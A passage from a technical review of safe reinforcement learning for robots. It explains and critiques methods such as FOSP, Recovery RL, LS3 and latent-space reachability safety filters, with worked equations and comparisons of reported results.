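FOSP's policy objective depends on u, an estimate of the probability that the policy will avoid every violation from the current state:

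objective = u × (reward advantage) − (1 − u) × (cost advantage)

The advantages measure how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average action. The agent mostly pursues reward when u is 0.9 and mostly tries to get out of danger when u is 0.2. An augmented Lagrangian adds a further penalty on predicted cost.

During fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues freeze the policy learned from recorded data and train a new one alongside it. Each proposes an action, which the agent scores as

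score = predicted reward / largest possible reward − predicted cost / largest possible cost

The agent then picks one of the two at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/α), so a smaller α makes the scores matter more. It can therefore still choose a dangerous action. With a discount of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the largest possible discounted total cost is about 100, so a certain collision lasting one step lowers the score by only 0.01. If two actions have equal predicted reward and only one leads to such a collision, the agent would choose the safe one just 52% of the time with an α of 0.1, and almost always with an α of 0.001.

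FOSP averaged a reward of 16.2 and a cost of 0.54 on five camera tasks, with five seeds each, after half a million steps of fine-tuning. A version of SafeDreamer that was also trained on recorded data and then fine-tuned had a reward of 12.5 and a cost of 1.01. Before fine-tuning, FOSP's cost was 18.1 on PointPush1 and 9.5 on PointButton1, so training on recorded data alone did not make the agent safe on every task.

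Cao and colleagues also varied the mix of safe and unsafe data on PointGoal2. More safe data made the agent aggressive, with high reward and frequent violations, and more unsafe data made it too cautious to explore. They attribute both effects to inaccurate cost predictions from the unbalanced data. Class imbalance does bias a cost head in these two directions, but the mix also changes what the policy and critics learn, so the test does not isolate the cost head's effect.

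Cao and colleagues then tested FOSP on a real Franka robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The arm used images from a fixed camera and its own position, and people recorded successes and collisions by hand. The three tasks had unfamiliar obstacles or targets, and the arm attempted each task 20 times before and 20 times after 40 training updates on new data. Across the three tasks, collisions fell from 32 to 14 and successes rose from 18 to 35 out of 60 trials. Even after the updates, the arm hit something in nearly a quarter of the trials. They tested no other agent on the real arm, so these results do not show whether choosing between two policies worked better than ordinary fine-tuning.

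### Predicting contact from a planned motion

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies predicted cost to a vision-language-action policy, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. It uses a Lagrange multiplier rather than switching policies or rejecting plans. The policy proposes commands in chunks of eight steps. The cost head takes an unusual input, the latent state before the chunk together with the eight proposed commands, and outputs a contact probability for each step.

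Most cost heads score a state that the world model has already predicted. This head has to learn how the commands lead to contact, but errors in the eight frames imagined for a chunk cannot affect its output for that chunk. Those errors can affect the next chunk, which starts from an imagined latent state. The world model, adapted from a video generator, can therefore still cause wrong cost predictions in long rollouts.

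For each situation, the policy proposes 16 trajectories, and the world model predicts their results. A trajectory's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the multiplier rises if the trajectories' average cost exceeds 0.2. A trajectory with a contact probability of 1 at three steps and 0 elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, so the constraint can allow brief contacts that count as failures in the test. Training still favours trajectories with less predicted contact while the multiplier is above zero, but the multiplier falls towards zero if the average cost stays below 0.2.

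The tests of SafeDojo used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with obstacles near the target (Level I) or along the arm's path (Level II). The training data for each group of four tasks contained 750 simulated trajectories with collisions and 750 without. The main measure was the percentage of attempts that completed the task without any collision. On Level I, SafeDojo averaged 8.25 percentage points higher than the strongest of six comparison methods. On Level II, which the policy never trained on, it was competitive with the strongest model-free method.

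On a real Franka arm, *SafeDojo* had the highest average rate of safe success across five tasks. The real training data was 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so the cost head had learned about contact only in simulation. The comparison methods included two that train in a world model without a safety constraint and one that constrains cost without a world model. These comparisons help show the value of combining a world model with a safety constraint, but none of them replaces the cost head with a different predictor.

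### What can be compared across these tests

Four of the agents used Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium, but their scores do not form a single ranking.

| Agent | Input | Steps in the environment | Limit on predicted cost | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection planner | Object positions | 10,000 | No violation in eight steps | 3 |
| SPOWL | Body sensors and lidar | 5 million | 0.1 in policy training, relative in planning | Not given |
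| Nightmare Dreamer | Camera images | 1 million | Not given | Not given |
| FOSP | Camera images | 0.5 million after recorded data | Zero | 5 |

SafeDreamer's scores depend heavily on the test setup. On PointGoal1, it had a reward of 12.0 and a cost of 10.3 in SPOWL's tests, but 19.2 and 0.02 in FOSP's. SPOWL's tests used sensor readings and FOSP's used images, but this may not explain the gap, since Huang and colleagues also reported good results with sensor readings. The settings may have suited one setup better than the other.

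Comparisons are more reliable between agents tested in the same study, especially if the agents share predictors, as the three planners of Liu and colleagues do. SafeLIBERO's measure counts only attempts that succeed without a collision, so a robot arm that stays still gets no credit.

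## Robot trials of recovery policies and learned safe sets

The roughly 34,000 unsafe steps that LAMBDA took to learn one navigation task would do real damage on a physical robot. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) moved part of this harm to a stage where people can control it. They first recorded collisions on purpose. A safety critic learns from these recordings which actions are dangerous, and a recovery policy takes over when the critic's risk estimate gets too high. They tested the method in six simulated environments and on a surgical robot.

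### Learning risk from staged collisions

For the navigation tasks and the robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected the data by starting the agent at random positions and steering it into the nearest obstacle. The recordings do not have to show the task. Each recording contains a state, an action, the next state and the cost signal c. A violation ends the episode.

The critic learns to satisfy

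risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[risk(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. If the current state is already a violation, the risk is 1. Otherwise, it is the expected risk of the next step, reduced by the discount factor γ. The critic consists of two networks, and the agent uses the higher of their two outputs.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) use the same recursion in *Learning to be Safe*. Their agent learns the critic in an easy environment that tolerates failures, then uses it while learning a harder version of the task. At each step it samples several actions, discards those whose risk exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest, or takes the least risky one if none pass. In simulation, the agent fell in 1% of attempts at a route with a narrow bridge. A four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, a third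 as often as an unconstrained one. A simulated hand dropped the cube it was turning less often than with any other method, but did the task less well than without constraints. The critic became too pessimistic when it learned from all past data, because under reckless early policies even cautious first steps ended in failure. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained it on recent behaviour, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues raise a critic's estimates on purpose. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee, but it assumes an exact critic, earlier data that covers every state and action the agent will meet, and a safe action in every safe state. It also assumes that any action that can cause a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.

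### When the recovery policy takes over

Recovery RL has two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores violations, while the recovery policy minimises the critic's risk estimate. At every step the task policy proposes an action, and the critic estimates its risk. The agent takes that action if the risk is at or below a threshold, and otherwise takes the recovery policy's action.

In one of the navigation tasks, the discount was 0.8 and the threshold 0.3. Here is the correct critic output when a collision is certain:

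| Steps until the collision | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The recovery policy therefore takes over when a collision that is sure to happen is five steps away. But the output combines how likely a collision is with how soon it would happen, so a 50% chance of a collision passes the threshold only from two steps away. A 35% chance of a collision at the next step gives 0.28, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the robot can continue without recovery even when the risk of a collision is above 30%.

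The critic estimates the risk of the task and recovery policies working together, which affects when control switches to the recovery policy. Suppose the recovery policy can always stop the robot from two steps away from a hazard. The correct risk of driving forward from five steps away is then 0, because the recovery policy will step in later. As the recovery policy improves, a perfectly accurate critic would delay the switch until the last step at which recovery still works, which leaves the task policy as much freedom as possible but no margin for error.

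### How the agent stores a replaced action

After a switch to the recovery policy, the agent stores the step in two forms. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the agent carried out, while the task policy learns from the action it proposed, paired with the result of the recovery policy's action.

If the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs away, the agent stores "forward" as the action, along with the resulting position further from the goal. The task policy then learns that proposing "forward" there does not help. If the agent stored "back" instead, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and could keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested storing the executed action on a block-lifting task, and the agent rarely succeeded.

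On their project page, Thananjeyan and colleagues show this learning process in a maze. At first, the task policy keeps trying to go straight through the walls to the goal and the recovery policy keeps pushing the agent back, so control switches back and forth between the two. Late in training, the agent reaches the goal with few interventions. Wang (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also trains a safety critic and a recovery policy before the task, and identifies disagreement between the two policies as a problem in itself.

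### Simulated results

The six simulated tasks were three navigation tasks in which the agent knows its position, a maze it sees only through images, and two tasks of lifting a red block without toppling the blocks around it. In one of the lifting tasks, the agent also had to avoid a second arm that moved back and forth. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method, Recovery RL, with an unconstrained agent and five earlier safe methods. Four of these used the same pretrained critic, mostly to add a weighted risk penalty to the policy's objective, and the fifth subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Sharing the critic is a good design because it compares ways of using a prediction while keeping the predictor the same. However, they chose the discount and threshold for Recovery RL and then used those values for the other methods, which may have favoured their own.

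They scored each agent by its running totals during training:

score = (successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method, averaged over ten runs per task. Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the violation totals behind these ratios but don't list the numbers. The missing numbers matter because the score is very sensitive when violations are rare. An agent with 50 successes and no violations scores 51, but a single violation halves this to 25.5. Recovery RL had almost no violations in two of the navigation tasks, so a few violations could change the ratio a lot. In an earlier preprint, Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the range as 2 to 80 times.

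The score also leaves out the staged collisions. The table shows how many there were, and the percentage of training violations that happened when the recovery policy was already in control. The two percentages are for the two versions of the recovery policy, a network trained to minimise risk and a planner that searches for low-risk actions with a learned dynamics model.

| Task | Unsafe steps in the staged data | Recovery active at violation (network / planner) |
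|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 455 of 8,000 | Almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 778 of 8,000 | Almost no violations |
| Maze | 1,163 of 10,000 | 83% / 86% |
| Block lifting | 363 of 20,000 | 95% / 98% |
| Block lifting, moving arm | 896 of 20,000 | 55% / 27% |
| Maze from images | 3,466 of 20,000 | 72% / 58% |
| Surgical robot | 649 of 6,000 | 0% / not tested |

If the recovery policy was active when a violation occurred, the critic had raised an alarm but the agent still failed. A violation with the recovery policy inactive was a false-safe, because the critic had rated the last action safe. In ordinary block lifting, nearly all failures came after an alarm. With the moving arm, 73% of the planner version's violations came without one. A critic can learn where a wall is from staged collisions, but to predict contact with a moving arm, it must also predict where the arm will be next.

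The planner did much better than the network at block lifting, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the planner compensates for errors in the critic. It adds up the critic's outputs over several predicted steps, so one wrong output has less influence on the chosen action.

### The surgical robot

The physical trials used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical research robot whose cable-driven arms are delicate and somewhat imprecise. The robot had to bring its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only 48 × 64 pixel images from an overhead camera. A neural network predicted the collision labels from the motor currents and joint positions.

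In the robot trial, Recovery RL scored three times higher than the next best method. This is encouraging, but the trial had only three runs per method and two comparisons, an unconstrained agent and one with a Lagrange multiplier. An earlier figure of 12 times comes from a different task, in which the robot had to stay out of an invisible zone. The robot used the network version of the recovery policy, so the trial tested the critic and the switching rule without a world model.

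The last row of the table is the most informative about the critic, because none of the robot's violations happened while the recovery policy was active. The discount was 0.55 and the threshold 0.05, so the correct output one step before a certain collision is 0.55, but the critic must have rated the action before each violation at 0.05 or less. If the collisions were predictable, the critic's estimates were too low by a factor of at least ten. The collisions may instead have been accidents caused by imprecise cables, each with a probability below about 9%, which these settings would correctly allow. Thananjeyan and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the critic's quality limited performance.

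### Planning back to known successes

Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LS3*, plan in a learned latent space and require each plan to end somewhere the agent has succeeded from before. Their agent first trains an encoder that compresses a 64 × 64 image into 32 numbers. In that latent space, it trains five further components:

- an ensemble of networks that predicts the next latent state for each action
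- a constraint classifier, which estimates the probability that a latent state violates a constraint
- a goal classifier, which recognises that the task is complete
- a value function, which estimates how long the agent will take to reach the goal
- a safe-set classifier, which estimates whether a latent state belongs to a set from which the agent has reached the goal

Constraint labels do not influence the encoder, which learns only to reconstruct images, so it may discard details that the constraint classifier needs.

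The safe-set classifier could simply learn to output 1 for states on successful attempts and 0 for all others. But if the agent fails late in an otherwise good attempt, this would label the early states unsafe as well. Wilcox and colleagues train it towards

target = max(1 if the state was on a successful attempt, else 0; g × output for the next state)

with g between 0 and 1. With g = 0.9, a state on a failed attempt still gets a target of 0.9 if the classifier outputs 1 for the next state.

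At each step, a planner searches for a sequence of three or five actions, simulating every candidate 20 times. A plan's final state must probably lie in the safe set, and no more than 20% of its simulated futures may violate a constraint at any one step. The planner then ranks plans by predicted progress and carries out the first action of the best one. In the robot task, each decision took a million imagined steps, compared with 47,250 for SafeDreamer.

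These conditions are looser than they sound. The 20% limit applies to each step separately, so a five-step plan could pass even if a different four of the 20 futures failed at each of its four intermediate steps, 16 in total. The planner also enforces both conditions through large penalties, which led to more violations than outright rejection in tests by Liu and colleagues. The required classifier output starts at 0.8 in most tasks. If no plan ends in the safe set, the planner multiplies the requirement by 0.8 and tries again, so after three reductions an output of 0.41 is enough. This keeps the robot moving, but it relaxes the requirement when the agent knows no reliable way back.

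### What LS3 achieved

Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated tasks with image inputs, using ten runs each. The tasks were to move a point around an obstacle, reach a target with a two-joint arm, and push three blocks forward without knocking them off a table. The results table gives the percentage of training episodes that succeeded, followed by the percentage that violated a constraint. The penalty agent started from demonstrations and lost reward for violations.

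| Task | Penalty agent | Penalty agent with Recovery RL | LS3 without safe set | LS3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.1 | 81.8 / 1.9 | 98.8 / 0.5 |
| Reaching | 50.2 / 14.6 | 47.3 / 14.2 | 73.6 / 24.7 | 87.0 / 10.2 |
| Pushing | 42.5 / 3.3 | 46.6 / 5.4 | 36.6 / 12.2 | 64.8 / 10.7 |

LS3 had the highest success rate on every task. Requiring plans to end in the safe set also more than halved violations in reaching. The constraint classifier was the same with and without the safe set, so this is good evidence that predicting success is useful for safety.

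The pushing results are less favourable for LS3, which violated a constraint in about one episode in nine. Wilcox and colleagues attribute the other agents' lower rates to their rarely getting near the danger. This explanation clearly fits navigation, where those agents never reached the goal, but it fits pushing less well, because there they succeeded in over 40% of episodes. The ratio of successes to violations, roughly the measure used in the Recovery RL trials, is about 6 for LS3, 9 for the agent with Recovery RL and 13 for the plain penalty agent.

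These figures also weaken the case for Recovery RL. Adding a recovery policy to the penalty agent barely changed violations in reaching and raised them in pushing. Thananjeyan and Balakrishna worked on both studies, so a faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation. The advantage of switching policies probably depends on the task, and an accurate critic may be harder to learn from images in these tasks.

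Wilcox and colleagues also varied parts of the planner on the pushing task. Removing the constraint classifier led to more violations, and a stricter limit on its output generally led to fewer, so its predictions were informative about danger. Long planning horizons made the agent unreliable because the dynamics model's errors built up, while a horizon of one step kept it too close to what it already knew. A very high threshold for the safe set worsened performance because the planner exploited states that the safe-set classifier had wrongly scored highly.

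In the physical trial, the da Vinci robot guided one end of a cable to a target without letting its arm or the cable touch an obstacle. Collisions are hard to predict because the rest of the cable bends as the robot moves. LS3 learned a faster route than those in the 420 demonstrations it started from. Over three runs per method, it succeeded more often and violated constraints less often than the penalty agent, with or without Recovery RL. Neither version of the penalty agent learned the task.

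The robot received an image mask showing only the cable, and the goal stayed in the same place. The constraint classifier therefore probably learned the obstacle's location from the labels rather than the images. If the obstacle moved between attempts, the classifier would presumably keep flagging the old location and miss the new one.

### Harm in the data and a way out

Staging 649 unsafe steps is easy with plastic obstacles, but not with a car or near a patient. A smaller number can be enough. Recovery RL still did well on block lifting with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, and the smaller set would include about 18 unsafe steps if the proportion stayed the same. Removing the staged data hurt performance far more than freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining. The critic therefore learns to predict danger largely from situations that people thought to stage.

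Recovery must also still be possible when the predicted risk crosses the threshold. With a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, even a perfect critic gives only five steps' warning, two too few for a machine that needs seven steps to stop. A lower threshold or a higher discount would give earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a discount spreads the predicted risk over so much of the environment that the critic can barely separate safe states from unsafe ones. They suggest calling a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, five steps' warning would leave that person half a second to react.

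In FOSP, Cao and colleagues trained a policy that gives escape more weight as danger grows, but it too can escape only if a way out exists. Reachability-based safety filters learn a safety value to recognise states that have no way out.

A collision is easy to label when it happens, but the critic's estimate five steps earlier depends on its estimates for all the steps in between, so its early warnings are also its least certain. Suppose each backward step of the recursion is 5% too low. The estimated risk five steps before a certain collision is then 0.25 instead of 0.33, and the robot switches to its recovery policy four steps before the collision. With 10% errors, it switches three steps before. A robot that needs all five steps to stop would hit the obstacle with its recovery policy active. Thananjeyan and colleagues count such late switches as failures of the recovery policy, so their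 figures of 95% and 98% for block lifting may include violations that an earlier warning would have prevented.

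## Robot trials of safety filters built inside a world model

Recovery RL's critic discounts distant collisions, so it can miss them. Reachability analysis, an older method from control theory, instead estimates the safety value, which is the smallest safety margin the robot will reach if it does its best to avoid failure. Engineers have mostly used the method to avoid collisions, because they can write equations for a robot's motion and a formula for its distance to an obstacle. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, applied the method in the latent space of a world model, so that a robot could also avoid harms such as spilling candy.

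### The safety Bellman equation

The method starts with a failure classifier that assigns each latent state z a margin l(z), positive for safe states and negative for failed ones. During training, a safe example adds to the loss if its margin is below a constant δ, and a failed example adds to it if its margin is above −δ. With δ = 0.5, a safe state with a margin of 0.2 adds 0.3, and one with a margin of 0.8 adds nothing. The loss averages safe and failed examples separately, so rare failures count as much as common safe states. In the manipulation experiments, a squashing function keeps every margin between −1 and 1.

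The safety value V extends the classifier's judgement into the future:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the next latent state the world model predicts for an action. The value of a state is the lower of its current margin and the best value the robot can reach next.

In a chain of three states with margins of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, the last state is a failure. If the robot slides from each state to the next whatever it does, the second state has a value of min(0.1, −0.2) = −0.2, and so does the first. If the robot can brake and stay in the second state, that state has a value of 0.1, and the first has a value of min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.1.

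| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present margin | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Safety value, no way to stop | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Safety value, braking works | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

A head that outputs only the current margin gives 0.4 for the first state in both cases, so its output is the same for a robot that is certain to fail and one that can still brake.

The equation needs a change before a network can learn from it. When braking holds the robot in the second state, that state's value depends on itself, and 0.1 satisfies the equation, but so do 0 and −0.15. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted form, which has only one solution:

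V(z) = (1 − γ) × l(z) + γ × min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Discounting reduces the effect of distant failures on the value. Suppose every state before an unavoidable failure has a margin of 0.4 and the failure has a margin of −0.2. With γ = 0.9, the value is positive four or more steps before the failure, so those states look safe even though failure is unavoidable. With the γ = 0.9999 that Nakamura and colleagues used, the value stays negative up to about 4,000 steps before the failure.

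If the world model predicts several possible next states, the equation averages their values. When the robot is equally likely to reach a state with a value of 0.4 or one with a value of −0.2, the average is 0.1, which is positive even though the robot fails half the time. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a designer could use the worst of several sampled futures instead.

### Training and using the filter

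Engineers can solve the original equation exactly on a grid when a state has three dimensions, but the latent state in the simulated experiments has 544. Nakamura and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to train two networks, a critic that estimates the value and an avoiding policy that picks the action with the highest value. Both train inside the world model, without further unsafe trials on the robot. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded observation, because an arbitrary latent vector might not correspond to any real situation. In the navigation experiment, rollouts stop after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far.

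This training doesn't use the task's reward, so the same filter can check the actions of any policy or of a person controlling the robot. At every step, the world model predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the avoiding policy's action.

This rule is a least-restrictive filter because it overrides the task policy only when the robot is close to a state where failure is unavoidable. In theory a threshold of 0 is enough, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in simulated manipulation and 0.3 on a real arm to allow for errors and delays. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter would stop the robot in the chain example from entering the second state, even though it could still brake there.

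### A test with a known right answer

Nakamura and colleagues checked the filter against an exact solution using a simulated car that drives at 1 metre per second and can only steer. It has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so if it heads straight for the middle of the obstacle, it can't avoid a crash once it is within about half a metre of the edge, even though the present margin is still positive.

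The world model learned from camera images and the car's heading in 2,000 random drives, with failure labels from the simulator. A comparison filter learned its value function with the same software, but used the car's true position and dynamics. The error rates below were calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect classifications. F1 is a combined measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

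| Filter | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe | F1 | Starting states kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.987 | 246 of 250 |
| Camera images | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.984 | 240 of 250 |

The F1 scores were almost equal, but the filter that used images made fewer dangerous errors and raised more false alarms. Its avoidance policy was slightly worse and crashed from 10 of the 250 starting states, although an exact controller could have stayed safe from all of them.

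This is strong evidence that the method can work from images under good conditions, with a stationary obstacle and random drives that covered the whole area. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on drives that went straight or turned left, the filter rated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. The filter was too cautious because the data didn't show the car escaping that way. If the data had left out a type of failure instead, the filter would have missed that danger.

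### Blocks that may tilt but not fall

The next test used a version of the simulated block-lifting task from the Recovery RL trials, with a green block between two red ones. The robot arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but fails if either falls over, so a rule against contact would be too strict.

In one recorded 28-step failure, the classifier flagged only the last step, when the red blocks were lying flat. The safety value had already turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

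Nakamura and colleagues then applied the filter to a DreamerV3 policy trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. They compared the filter with the risk critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, trained with the same world model and failure classifier, so this is a good comparison of the two ways to look ahead. They ran each method 50 times.

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
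| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot toppled blocks in 10 runs with the latent filter, compared with 18 without a filter. With the stricter risk critic, it toppled them in 11, a negligible difference, but almost never completed the task. The latent filter's main advantage here was that it interfered less.

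Nakamura and colleagues say their method is less sensitive to its settings. They tried two thresholds for the risk critic but report only one for their own filter, so this claim has little support. Even with the filter, the robot toppled a block in one run out of five.

### A bag of Skittles

In the hardware trials, a Franka robot arm handled an open bag of Skittles, and any candy falling out counted as a failure. Equations for this task would have to describe the arm, the soft bag, the candy and the table, and the cameras can't see the candy inside the bag. The training data consisted of 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 used random actions, 150 showed clean lifts and 150 showed spills. Labelling them was much easier than writing equations, and the lead author took about 2.5 hours to mark the frames where failure began.

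The world model, DINO-WM, uses an existing image network to encode the two camera views and learns to predict how the encoding changes. A person first controlled the arm with the filter switched on. The filter blocked sharp lifts by the closed end of the bag and slowed sideways movements, but it allowed lifts by the open end. Nakamura and colleagues describe these results but give no counts.

The researchers counted spills for two policies trained by imitation. The weak policy learned from 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. On an open bag, this grasp spills the candy. The strong policy learned from 100 safe lifts. Each policy ran 15 times with the filter and 15 times without it.

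The weak policy spilled candy in 11 runs (73.4%) without the filter and 4 runs (26.4%) with it. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Three of the four spills with the filter were a single Skittle, whereas the unfiltered policy often lost about 85% of the bag. The strong policy dropped a single Skittle in one run with the filter and in one run without it.

These results are encouraging, but Nakamura and colleagues counted only runs in which the robot grasped the bag. They scored only how often and how much the bag spilled, so a robot that gripped the bag and never lifted it would have had a perfect score.

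### When the filter stops the robot

Some of the same researchers later measured this in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025). They ran 60 trials per method on the Skittles task, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Method | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Least-restrictive filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
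| Smooth filter, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth filter, smoothed classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The least-restrictive filter prevented every spill, but the robot lifted the bag no more often than before. In effect, it stalled in the trials where it would have spilled the candy. Stalling is better than spilling, but a robot that stalls in most trials is not much use, and people might switch the filter off.

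The smooth filter looks for a small correction to the proposed action. It samples thousands of actions and picks the one closest to the proposal whose value is at least

ε + α × (best available value − ε)

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, a robot whose best available value is 0.45 may take an action with a value as low as 0.39. When the best value falls to 0.15, the action's value must be at least 0.135. The robot can therefore approach danger only in smaller and smaller steps, and the filter can steer it towards a safer grasp.

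This works only if the value changes gradually. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump from strongly safe to strongly failed, so many actions get the same high value until it is almost too late to avoid failure. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove that a smoother margin gives a tighter limit on how abruptly the value can change. They add a term to the classifier's loss that makes the margin change at a steady rate between safe and failed examples, without extra labels. In a simulated car test, this cut the margin's largest jump between steps from 1.2 to 0.17.

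The critic also has to train on the task policy's actions. If it trains only on the avoiding policy's cautious movements, its training data include few of the grasps it will need to evaluate. When the researchers left the task policy's actions out of training, the smooth filter spilled candy in 20% of trials with a fixed unsafe lift.

In the table, the least-restrictive filter stalled in 62% of trials even with the smoothed classifier. The smooth filter with an ordinary classifier did no better, so the improvement required both changes. All the remaining stalls happened from one starting position. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues attribute them to the filter pushing the arm into situations that its imitation policy had not learned to handle.

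### Choosing the forbidden outcome at run time

Each of these filters uses a fixed definition of failure, so a new definition requires a new classifier and a new safety value. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains a single filter that takes an image of the forbidden outcome as an input. For example, if a user gives a table-sweeping robot a picture of chocolates in one corner, the robot keeps chocolates out of that corner.

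The margin in AnySafe is the negative of the similarity between the current latent state and the encoded image. Similarities computed from the raw latent states were poor, so Agrawal and colleagues added a small network, the failure projector, that maps each state to 32 numbers. They trained it on pairs of images with a known similarity. In a simulated car task, the similarity depended on the squared distance between the car's two positions, and positions 0.5 metres apart had a similarity of about 0.82.

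During training, any recorded image can be the forbidden outcome. The critic and the avoiding policy take the encoded image and the current state as input, and otherwise learn from the same discounted equation as before.

A threshold determines how similar a state must be to the image to count as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples. They collect pairs of images that a user would consider the same outcome and choose a threshold that most of these pairs pass. With 999 pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 900th highest similarity. A new matching pair then passes at least 90% of the time if it comes from the same distribution as the held-out pairs. Lowering the permitted miss rate enlarges the forbidden region.

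The filter compares both the similarity measure and the safety value with the same threshold, but the guarantee covers only the similarity measure. Agrawal and colleagues prove that sharing the threshold is valid if the safety value is exact, but a learned value has errors.

AnySafe was tested on the simulated car with 50 different forbidden images, whereas the fixed filters had to avoid only one region in the centre. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of safe and unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly.

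| Filter | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed region, true position | 3.0% | 1.8% | 97.6% |
| Fixed region, images | 4.1% | 2.9% | 96.5% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% | 94.2% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 75.5% |

(The published table calls the first column a false-positive rate. Its precision and recall figures make sense only if "positive" means safe, so these are the dangerous errors.)

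Agrawal and colleagues consider AnySafe comparable to a filter trained for one constraint. Its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, but it missed twice as many unsafe states. Its avoiding policy kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states, compared with 90.8% for the fixed filter that used images.

The projector was essential for measuring similarity, but it kept the car's position and lost its heading. As a result, when the filter received only projected states, its avoiding policy kept the car safe for just 50.4% of starting states. The best version used the projector for the margin and the full latent state for everything else.

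Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a real Franka arm by replaying 30 sweeping motions that brought objects close to a forbidden region, each with its own image. They report that the objects came too close in fewer than 2% of cases. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, did worse, and none detected a forbidden region that lay between two of the regions they were trained for. This is an advantage of AnySafe, although the fixed filters had never trained on the in-between region.

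AnySafe has been tested only on forbidden positions, and its training labels were distances between objects or cars. An engineer could have written these constraints as equations. The experiments therefore support choosing among many constraints at run time, but they don't show that specifying a constraint with a picture of a spill would work equally well. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the forbidden image resembles one in the world model's training data.

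### Labels in place of equations

Learned margins are most useful for harms that have no simple formula. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give examples such as toppling an object indirectly, destabilising a stack, or putting something heavy on a fragile surface. Their filter takes a written sentence describing the constraint as input. In simulated manipulation tasks, it reduced violations and generalised partly to constraints that were not in its training data.

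The drawback is that the filter depends on everything it has learned. Nakamura and colleagues trained the Skittles filter only on red bags on a wooden table. When they replayed an unsafe lift, the filter also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black tablecloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the Classic bag, the filter intervened before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image network recognised the bags as similar, but the world model predicted their movement wrongly. If so, a better failure classifier would not have helped. Adaptive filters, such as the one in *When World Models Lie* (2026), are meant to cope with such prediction errors.

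The latent state can also lack the information a filter needs, as it does when the cameras can't see a hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found that this can happen even when the hazard is in plain view. In their simulated maze, a ball had to avoid walls and a block that was visible in the camera images. The world model learned to predict its own next latent state, and that state retained almost no trace of the block. They set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of unsafe actions:

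| Source of the latent state | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block only |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 15% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 16% | 3% |

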